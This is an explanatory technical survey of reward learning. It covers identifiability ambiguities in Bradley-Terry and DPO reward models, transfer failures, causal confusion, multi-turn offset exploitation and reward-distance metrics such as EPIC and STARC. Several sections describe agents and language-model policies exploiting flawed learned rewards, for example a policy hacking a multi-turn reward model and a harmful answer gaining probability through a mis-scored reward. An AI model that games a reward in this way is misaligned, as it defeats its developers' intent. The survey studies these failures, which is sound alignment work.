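Learned rewards can fail even when the dynamics stay the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments. They then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Most earlier work had tested only the original agent, which trains while the algorithm is still adjusting the reward.

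One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, ten reward functions were learned and five new agents were trained on each. With more training, the original agents scored higher on the true reward but the new agents scored lower.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that this reversal comes from the training data. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so the simulated labeller mostly compared segments of good running. With 1 million steps, the segments covered poor and good running more evenly. A new agent begins with random movements, and a reward function trained on few segments of poor running may give it little useful guidance.

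McKinney and colleagues examined a related failure in a grid world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the data included little from the outer room, and the learned reward sometimes had spuriously high values there. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five separately trained reward networks, the spurious peaks became lower and every new agent did at least as well as its original. The averaging barely affected the original agents, so tests on those agents alone would not have revealed the difference.

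These failures come from poor coverage, so more varied comparisons could in principle fix them, whereas no comparison can determine the rewards of steps that were impossible under the old dynamics. A change in dynamics can also push an agent into states that the original agent rarely visited, so the experiments suggest that transfer could fail even when every step in the new environment was possible in the old one. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and true rewards were simple. Longer training of the original agent also did not significantly worsen the new agents in their grid worlds, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

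### Moved walls and disabled legs

Most of the experiments that do change the dynamics learn the reward from demonstrations, and many use two tests from Fu and colleagues' work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and derives a reward function from it. In both tests, the researchers learn a reward in one environment and train a new policy on it in another:

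- **Shifting maze:** a point must reach a goal. During reward learning it has to go around a wall on the left, and afterwards around a wall on the right.
- **Disabled ant:** a four-legged simulated robot learns to run forwards. The researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes a change to the environment from a change to the agent's body. In both cases the objective stays the same but the best policy changes, so copying the old behaviour isn't enough. For example, the disabled ant agent can no longer move sideways, according to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

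*Learning Robust Rewards* compared AIRL with an older method, GAN-GCL, using state-only and state-action rewards for each. Only AIRL with state-only rewards consistently reached the goal in the changed maze. With the same method, the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. This fits the earlier argument that state-action rewards come to depend on the old dynamics. However, the tests favour state-only rewards, because such rewards can express both of the goals tested, reaching a place and running forwards.

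Later work found AIRL's results hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the ant test with 16 demonstrations but could not match the AIRL performance published by Fu and colleagues. With f-IRL's own method, the ant learned to prop itself on the disabled legs and crawl. *OPIRL* (2021) used a changed maze, an ant with legs twice as long and an ant with two shortened front legs. It reports that the other inverse reinforcement learning methods it tested did not come close to optimal performance in the maze.

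Transfer can also depend on the algorithm that trains the agent while AIRL learns the reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, both for learning the reward and for training a new policy with it. The tests included mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. In the first group of tests, rewards learned with PPO transferred well whichever algorithm trained the new policy, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly with either. Part of the difference may come from how well each algorithm fitted the demonstrations. However, many reward functions are consistent with the same demonstrations, and the choice of training algorithm can affect which one AIRL finds.

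## What does the ambiguity mean for language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train one on human preferences, developers usually show labellers a prompt x and two answers, and ask which answer is better. A reward model then learns a score r(x,y) for each answer y. The prompt is the start state and the answer is a full trajectory, so the earlier results about full trajectories apply. But both answers in a pair share a prompt, so labellers never compare trajectories from different start states.

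### An unknown number for every prompt

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in score, so adding the same number to both answers' scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. This number can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the DPO training method, therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. In terms of shaping, f(x) is minus the potential at the start state.

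The ambiguity is larger than textbooks sometimes suggest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding one constant to every score has no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general version, in which the constant can differ between prompts. A data set with 50,000 different prompts therefore leaves 50,000 constants undetermined.

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves two short lemmas about equivalent reward functions.

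**Lemma 1.** They give the same preferences.

After adding f(x), the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

exp(r(x,y₁) + f(x)) / [exp(r(x,y₁) + f(x)) + exp(r(x,y₂) + f(x))]

Every term contains the factor exp(f(x)), which cancels.

**Lemma 2.** They have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty.

With a penalty of weight α (papers on DPO usually write β), the earlier formula for the best policy becomes

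π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both Z(x) and every numerator by exp(f(x)/α), so the policy stays the same.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, A's score is 1, B's score is 2, and α is 1. The numerators are 1.63 and 2.96, so Z is 4.59 and the best policy gives A 36% of the time and B 64%. Adding 5 to both scores multiplies both numerators and Z by about 148, so the percentages stay the same.

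The converse of Lemma 2 also holds. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = α log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x)

Two reward functions with the same best policy can differ only in the last term, which depends on the prompt alone. If the noise level is known, unlimited comparisons therefore determine the reward function except for exactly those changes that leave the best policy the same.

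DPO uses the same equation to train the language model without a separate reward model. When we substitute the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula, α log Z(x) cancels, and the formula predicts the labeller's choice from the language model's probabilities. Training adjusts those probabilities to fit the recorded choices. The model's implicit reward for an answer is α log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that each class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one function of this form.

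In the example, A and B originally scored 1 and 2, and this function assigns them −0.52 and 0.48. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that the same cancellation works with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The implicit reward is then α log π(y|x), which gives A −1.31 and B −0.31. B scores 1 higher than A in all three cases, but the absolute scores depend on the method.

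### Why scores for different prompts aren't comparable

Suppose a reward model gives 4 to an answer to a cooking prompt and 1 to an answer to a medical prompt. If we subtracted 5 from the score of every answer to the cooking prompt, the model would fit the labellers' comparisons equally well, but the medical answer would score higher. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence that the cooking answer is better.

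Developers can still use the scores to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but they can't safely apply one cutoff to all prompts, for example to discard weak training examples or to pass doubtful answers to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses such as safety checks, because a single score has no probabilistic meaning. Comparing two language models by average score is safe if both answer the same prompts, because the offsets cancel, but they may not cancel if the prompts differ.

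A common adjustment shifts each prompt's scores so that they average zero. This makes scores comparable across prompts only if the prompts' average answers are equally good. If every answer to one question is right and every answer to another is wrong, both sets of scores will still average zero.

In practice the offsets won't be random, because one neural network scores all the prompts and may generalise sensibly between them. Comparing answers to the same prompt can't confirm that it does, but rating individual answers can. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that a model that predicts such ratings accurately also predicts the differences between them. The reverse isn't true, because adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves the differences correct but makes the ratings wrong. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025)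 uses several scored answers to the same prompt to estimate log Z(x), the term that cancels in comparisons.

### Dividing a score among tokens

We can also treat each token as a step. The state is then the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues describe this environment as a tree, because tokens are only added to the text and so exactly one path leads to each state.

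The tree structure makes the shaping ambiguity as large as it can be. We can assign any rewards to the tokens before the marker that ends the answer, then choose the marker's reward to restore the answer's original total. Without discounting, this is shaping with a potential equal to the reward added so far. A grid allows less freedom because several routes can pass through the same square, and a change to the rewards has to balance on all of them.

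Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the only possible answers are "It is Canberra", with a score of 2, and "It is Sydney", with a score of −1. The table shows four ways to divide these scores.

| Token | All at the end | On the city | Misleading | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0 | 2 | −6 | 0.64 |
| End after "Canberra" | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
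| Sydney | 0 | −1 | 3 | −2.36 |
| End after "Sydney" | −1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Total for "It is Canberra" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Total for "It is Sydney" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2.36 |

The right answer scores 3 higher in every column, so we can't use labellers' choices to tell the columns apart. Someone who read the token rewards in the third column would conclude that people like the word "Sydney" and dislike "Canberra".

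The first column is the usual choice when developers train a separate reward model, which scores only the finished answer. For the last column, the reference policy picks each city half the time and α is 1. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that DPO's implicit reward for a token is

α log π(a|s) − α log π_ref(a|s)

They also show that this equals the original reward shaped with V\*, the best expected future return after subtracting the KL penalty. DPO therefore learns a form of optimal advantage, as Knox and colleagues' algorithms do when people judge by regret.

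For a given α and reference policy, unlimited comparisons determine these token rewards, because the rewards depend only on the differences between complete answers. But the rewards measure how much training should raise or lower a token's probability, not how much people value the token. If the reference policy already wrote "Canberra" 99% of the time, DPO's reward for that word would be 0.01 instead of 0.64, and the reward for "Sydney" would be −2.99. A reward near zero may only mean that the reference policy was already likely to write the token.

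DPO's token rewards can still help locate mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of an online post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. A model trained with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries gave the altered words lower rewards and the other words about the same rewards as before. This was a qualitative test on a few examples, and the researchers called for a larger study.

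With unlimited data, these ways of dividing the score need not lead to different final policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and training with a separate reward model reach the same policy if both can represent the same reward functions and the optimal policy, and optimisation is perfect. With limited data, the choice can matter. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) construct a task where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a separate reward model fitted to favour rewards that use few features can reduce the error to about k·log(d)/n. For 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 1,000/n and 35/n. They chose the task to bring out this difference, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

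### Can comparing openings choose a division?

If labellers judged the opening of an answer only by the rewards it already contained, their choices would narrow down the token rewards, as comparisons of short segments do. But it is hard to judge an opening like "It is" without considering what might follow.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore score an opening by its rewards so far plus V\* for the state it reaches. They prove that comparing openings of equal length in this way leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole answers. But this comparison doesn't help to choose between divisions of the score. Shaping adds Φ(s) − Φ(s₀) to the rewards of an opening that ends in state s, and it lowers V\*(s) by Φ(s), so the sum changes by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for both openings.

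Their method, POET, instead aims to give early tokens more weight in training. It cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeps the original label. To check those labels, the researchers had language models complete the shortened answers and a reward model score the results. The original order held in 91% to 98.5% of cases across three settings.

On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, POET raised the length-adjusted win rate of one 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO from 12.9% to 24.7%. A Llama 3 model that already followed instructions well improved less, from 65.9% to 70.4%, and its unadjusted win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. Changing which tokens the training emphasises can therefore affect the policy, even though every division of the score fits the comparisons equally well.

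### When the policy can influence the next prompt

The offset f(x) is harmless in single-turn training because the policy cannot influence the prompt. In a longer conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. A reward model trained on comparisons of single replies in the same context can have a different offset for every context, so a policy can earn reward by steering the conversation towards contexts with high offsets.

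A two-turn example shows how this happens. A user's printer has stopped working. The assistant can first ask for the printer's model, worth 0, or guess the cause, worth 1 because people slightly prefer an immediate suggestion. If it asks, it can then offer a specific fix, worth 4, or vague advice, worth 2. If it guesses, the guess turns out to be wrong, and the assistant can then try again, worth 2, or insist it was right, worth 0.

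Labellers compare only replies in the same context. Their choices show that guessing is better by 1 in the first turn, and that one reply is better by 2 in each second-turn context. A reward model that subtracts 3 from the reward of both replies after the question fits these choices perfectly.

| Conversation | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then specific fix | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
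| Ask, then vague advice | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Guess, then try again | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Guess, then insist | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The assistant should ask first under the true reward, but the learned reward favors guessing. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this error. If α is 1 and the reference policy chooses each option half the time in every context, the best policy asks first 73% of the time under the true reward and 12% of the time under the learned one.

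In general, the learned total for a conversation is

true total + f(first context) + f(second context)

The first offset is the same for every conversation, but the second depends on what the assistant did. The assistant makes the wrong choice whenever the offset after the guess exceeds the offset after the question by more than 1. The second offset would be harmless if the reward for the first reply contained an equal and opposite amount, as in potential shaping, but comparisons of single replies do nothing to create that balance.

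Some current training methods add up scores from different contexts. In the multi-turn experiment of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and the reward for the conversation is the average of these scores. Averaging divides the offsets by the number of turns but doesn't remove them. The policy learned to exploit the reward model, for instance by asking several questions at once. Prompt offsets probably don't explain this, because the same habit appeared in single-turn training, where offsets don't affect the best policy.

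### Removing the offset from conversations

A developer could avoid the offset by training each reply separately, so that the policy gains nothing from the context it creates. But the assistant in the printer example would then guess, because guessing is better in the first turn. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* notes that policies trained this way improve the immediate reply at the expense of the whole conversation. Training replies separately would work if labellers judged the first reply by where it was likely to lead, because they would then prefer the question and nobody would need to add scores across contexts.

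Another approach compares each reply with a reference reply in the same context. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) does this for spoken dialogue, on the grounds that many aspects of a conversation are hard to capture in one absolute score. Subtracting the reference reply's score cancels the unknown offset but also removes any real difference between contexts. If a developer adds these relative scores over several turns, the policy can gain by reaching contexts where the reference reply is poor. Suppose the reference assistant asks first and then gives the specific fix, but would insist after a guess. Asking and then giving the fix earns 0 relative to this reference, while guessing and then trying again earns 1 + 2 = 3. The assistant guesses again, this time because the reference reply after a guess is so bad.

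Comparing whole conversations with the same opening provides the missing information. A Bradley-Terry labeller with β = 1 would prefer the best conversation starting with a question over the best one starting with a guess 73% of the time, whereas the learned reward in the table predicts 12%. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) also allows comparisons between conversations with different prompts. If such comparisons connected all the contexts, they would leave only one constant undetermined. But labellers would have to judge the replies without being swayed by which prompt was more interesting or easier to answer.

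*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, notes that when DPO is applied to whole conversations, the normalising term no longer cancels between the two sides of a comparison. One reason is that users' messages are unpredictable. Within a single answer, each token leads to exactly one next state, so the intermediate V\* terms cancel. When a user replies, the conversation may continue better or worse than expected, and the difference between the expected and actual values of V\* stays in the sum. DPO's implicit reward for a conversation therefore leaves out luck in the user's replies, as corrected regret does, while a labeller may be judging the result, which includes that luck.

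The survey also describes multi-turn variants of DPO, and reports that multi-turn preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.5% to 83.9%. Mathematics has checkable answers, so this is weak evidence about conversations where only a labeller can judge success.

When developers can measure success, they can use the outcome as the reward. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a resolved issue and a purchase as examples. An outcome reward measures every conversation on the same scale, so it has no separate offset for each context, but it covers only what the developer chose to measure.

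The developer may still want to divide the outcome reward among turns to speed up learning. *UserRL* (2025) tries several ways of assigning reward to turns, such as treating all turns equally or crediting each turn with the discounted rewards that follow, and describes each as a different "inductive bias". *TAMTRL* (2026) uses outside information from a teacher model to train a model that reads a long text in parts and updates its notes each turn. If the final answer is correct, each turn earns a reward in proportion to the probability that the teacher assigns to that turn's notes. Dividing the reward is harmless if the turn rewards in every run still add up to the outcome reward. If they don't, two runs with equally correct answers can earn different totals, and training then favors the run with the higher total.

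## How can one tell whether a learned reward is close enough?

Most of the results so far assume unlimited comparisons. A real data set leaves every ambiguity that unlimited comparisons would leave, plus any that its particular examples fail to resolve. An engineer therefore needs a way to check whether a learned reward is good enough to use. A reward function can do well on the obvious check, accuracy on comparisons held back from training, and still produce a useless agent.

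### What a limited set of comparisons rules out

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The return of a trajectory is then w·F, where w is the list of weights and F lists the trajectory's total for each feature. If a noiseless labeller prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights must satisfy

w·[F(A) − F(B)] > 0

Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The feasible set contains the weights that no answer rules out.

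Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that must pick a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the labeller chooses a large red box over a small blue one. If each feature is 1 for "large" or "red" and 0 otherwise, the difference in features is always (1, 1), and the answers show only that

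w(size) + w(red) > 0

The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all satisfy this, and more comparisons of the same kind would not separate them. With Bradley-Terry noise, the choice frequencies would determine the sum of the two weights, but not how it divides between size and colour. Comparing a large blue box with a small red one would show which weight is greater.

The learning algorithm still has to pick weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only move the weights along the differences in the data, so here it gives size and colour equal weight. If someone had recorded redness as 3 instead of 1, the differences would be (1, 3) and the weights would be proportional to them. The learned reward would then favour a small red box over a large blue one because of the units chosen for colour.

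Better-chosen comparisons remove this ambiguity, but not the one caused by shaping. Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data won't reveal it, because a reward function that depends only on colour ranks all of them correctly. Even if one pair in a hundred breaks the link between size and colour, it still ranks at least 99% of pairs correctly.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad agents

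In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage such correlations do in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by adding random actions to an expert policy, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. That is the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so there were many labels but much less variety in the behaviour they compared. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

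They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the learned-reward agent's result first and the true-reward agent's second.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
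| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward functions gave the bad agent a higher return than the good one in every task, so poor training of the agent can't explain the failures. The reward functions were wrong about behaviour that the data didn't contain.

In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth, which is negative behind the mouth, was almost as good a predictor as the absolute distance. A reward of minus the signed distance correctly ranks a distance of 0 above a distance of 5, but it also ranks −5 above 0, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the data. The agent folded its arm and spun much faster than any arm in the training trajectories, which turned a small error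 into a large learned return.

Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the true reward uses the misleading feature. Leaving out relevant features was harmful. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the success rate in one version of the feeding task fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent that couldn't observe the food either, but had the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time.

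Noisy labels made the policies much worse without lowering test accuracy by much. With Bradley-Terry noise, the reward model was at least as accurate on the test set as with noiseless labels, yet the resulting policy was far worse. In theory, this noise provides extra information about the sizes of rewards, but that did not help with the data available. Tien and colleagues also found that some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

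### Asking labellers for reasons

A labeller who explains a choice, for example by saying "because the box is larger", gives the learner information that the choice alone doesn't. Hwang and colleagues built a method that uses such reasons. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector, and a language model turns the reason into a direction in the same space. The method splits each trajectory's vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the part along the direction explain the choice, and one version also penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder.

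They tested this version on four simulated tasks in which a robot has to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model, working from images, preferred the correct trajectory.

| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
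|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

The pulling model went from perfect to almost always wrong, so it had mostly learned colour. Training on all four tasks together helped even without reasons, presumably because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, which made colour a poor predictor overall. Including reasons added another 13 to 43 percentage points.

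The benefit was smaller when the models received the positions and properties of objects instead of images. Adding reasons raised average accuracy after the swap from 71% to 88% when the model trained on two tasks, but only from 86% to 88% when it trained on four. Labellers may not need to explain every choice. Accuracy on the swapped picking task was 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, compared with 54% for the standard method trained on that task alone.

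A program generated all the labels, and in the main version of these tasks the reason was always that the cube was larger. Real people may give vague or incomplete reasons, or may not know why they prefer something. The researchers could also measure the improvement only because they knew which correlation to break. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, by Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, offers a small benchmark for this kind of confusion, but an engineer with a new data set has no list of its false correlations.

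### Why a low average error can allow high regret

Low error on held-out data doesn't show that a learned reward is close enough, because the reward can still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and take any policy with high regret, meaning that its expected true return falls far short of the best policy's. Let p be the fraction of the held-out data made up of steps this policy might take. A learned reward could be 1 on those steps and correct everywhere else. Its average error on the held-out data would be at most p, but the policy would get the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy would do better under the learned reward. If p is 0.1%, the average error is at most 0.001, yet optimizing the learned reward could select this policy, however high its regret.

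The error does limit the regret if the test data cover everything. Suppose each action in each state makes up at least a share m of the data, and the average error is ε. The error for any single action is then at most ε/m. Adding up these errors over a run gives a total of at most ε/[m(1 − γ)], and this can both lower the learned return of the best policy and raise that of the chosen one, so

regret ≤ 2ε / [m(1 − γ)]

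On a grid with 100 squares and four actions, m is at most 1/400. With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 would require an average error below 0.000125.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions that still allow high regret. They also show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

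The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise an ordinary one. Ordinary answers score 0, and the harmful one should score −10, but the reward model gives it 10. If both answers in each test pair come from this language model, only about 0.2% of pairs contain exactly one harmful answer, so the mistake lowers test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. With a penalty weight of 1, the harmful answer's probability after training is

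0.001·e¹⁰ / (0.001·e¹⁰ + 0.999) ≈ 96%

A weight of 10 would keep it below 0.3%, but would also limit how much the model could learn from correct scores.

### Removing shaping before measuring distance

We could measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one instead of testing it on comparisons. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because harmless shaping and scaling also change the reward values. In the two-route task, for example, the true and shaped rewards differ by up to 10 on a single step.

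Another option is to train an agent on the learned reward and see how well it does. This is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm. A good result may not carry over to a new environment either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore proposed a direct measure called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It begins by converting each reward function to a standard form:

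C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for entering s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from every reward for leaving s′. The average of γR(s′,A,S′) therefore falls by γΦ(s′), which cancels the addition. Likewise, the average of −R(s,A,S′) rises by Φ(s), which cancels the subtraction at s. The remaining terms contain only the average potential and also cancel.

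EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over steps drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2], which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have a distance of 0.

EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that would not show up in a trained agent's behaviour. On a 3 × 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions that penalise a dangerous row by different amounts. The best path is the same under both if moves are reliable, but if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is 0.27.

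Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using reward function R₂ when R₁ is correct is at most

16·K·‖R₁‖·D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of the rewards, and K says how much more often the two optimal policies take any step than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds under any dynamics, but it can be very loose. With uniform coverage of the 100-square grid, the general limit on K is 40,000.

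EPIC was tested on the maze from the AIRL experiments, where a wall moves after reward learning. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the return, measured by the true reward, of an agent trained on that reward in the changed maze. Training on the true reward gave a return of −6.6.

| Reward function | Random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | Return in changed maze |
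|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

The distance predicted the return well for the learned rewards. The researchers designed the last reward to make the distance misleading. This reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert never goes near it, so the distance is small when coverage comes from either one alone. The mixture reveals the problem because the expert gets past the wall and random moves then stray from the path.

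Tien and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When they measured EPIC distance on the steps from reward learning, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels. When they used the steps that agents took during training, the rewards learned from clean labels were closer. The steps that matter most are often unavailable until an agent has trained on the reward.

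### Using only steps that can happen

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it uses rewards for steps that can't occur. In the two-route task there are sixteen ordered pairs of states, but only five are possible steps, counting staying at the end. Suppose a network has learned the shaped rewards for the possible steps and outputs 0 for all other pairs, as the true reward does. Every run then has the correct return. But if we draw states uniformly and take the correlation over the four steps of the two routes, the EPIC distance is 0.63, not much lower than for unrelated rewards.

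Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. Its standard form is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. In the two-route task, with left and right equally likely, this gives −0.45 for going left, 0.45 for going right and 0 for both final steps, under the true and shaped rewards alike. The distance is 0, and the gap of 0.9 between left and right is the true gap in return.

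In a simulated arm task, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward model fitted to numerical rewards with one fitted to comparisons. The results below use random moves as coverage.

| Reward model | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to numerical rewards | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 33 |

The worse model was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC, while DARD ranked the two models correctly. But their DARD distances differed by only about 0.01, while the returns differed hugely. In the other task, where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the model fitted to comparisons had a larger DARD distance, 0.11, yet its agent did slightly better than one trained on the unshaped true reward. No single cut-off for "close enough" therefore works in every environment, since a distance that is harmless in one can be disastrous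 in another.

Unlike EPIC, DARD does not protect against changes in the dynamics. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable where all nearby steps have similar rewards, as in robotics with short time steps, because small errors in the model then dominate the comparison.

### Distances that bound regret in both directions

EPIC's regret bound grows with the size of the individual rewards, which can be much larger than the differences in reward that the agent's choices make. Suppose an agent chooses between actions a and b, and either one leads to a gain or loss of 1,000 with equal probability. R₁ gives 1 extra for action a, and R₂ gives 1 extra for action b. Over the four possible steps, the two reward functions are almost perfectly correlated, with an EPIC distance of 0.0005. But the best action is different under each, so an agent that follows R₂ loses the whole difference between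 the best and worst policies under R₁.

Skalse and colleagues prove in the STARC paper that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret relative to this range, whatever the dynamics. They argue that regret is better measured relative to the range, because this shows how much of the achievable reward the agent loses. Their result is consistent with the earlier bound, which limits absolute regret. In the example, that bound allows a regret of at least 8 when the range is only 1.

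Their own measures, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC metrics, remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One standard form is

C(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and S′ is drawn from the real dynamics. The result is divided by its overall size to remove scaling, and the distance is taken between the two results. In the gamble, averaging over the outcomes removes the gains and losses of 1,000 and leaves two exactly opposite rewards.

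Every STARC distance d is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way. For other pairs, write J₁ and J₂ for expected return under R₁ and R₂. If a policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂)

for some constant U that depends on the environment. There is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂). A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any two measures with both guarantees can differ by at most constant factors.

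Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because regret is always 0 where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by using the dynamics of one environment, so an engineer has to recompute the distance for each new environment. DARD also uses the dynamics, but it has no known regret bound, and rewards for impossible steps can still affect it.

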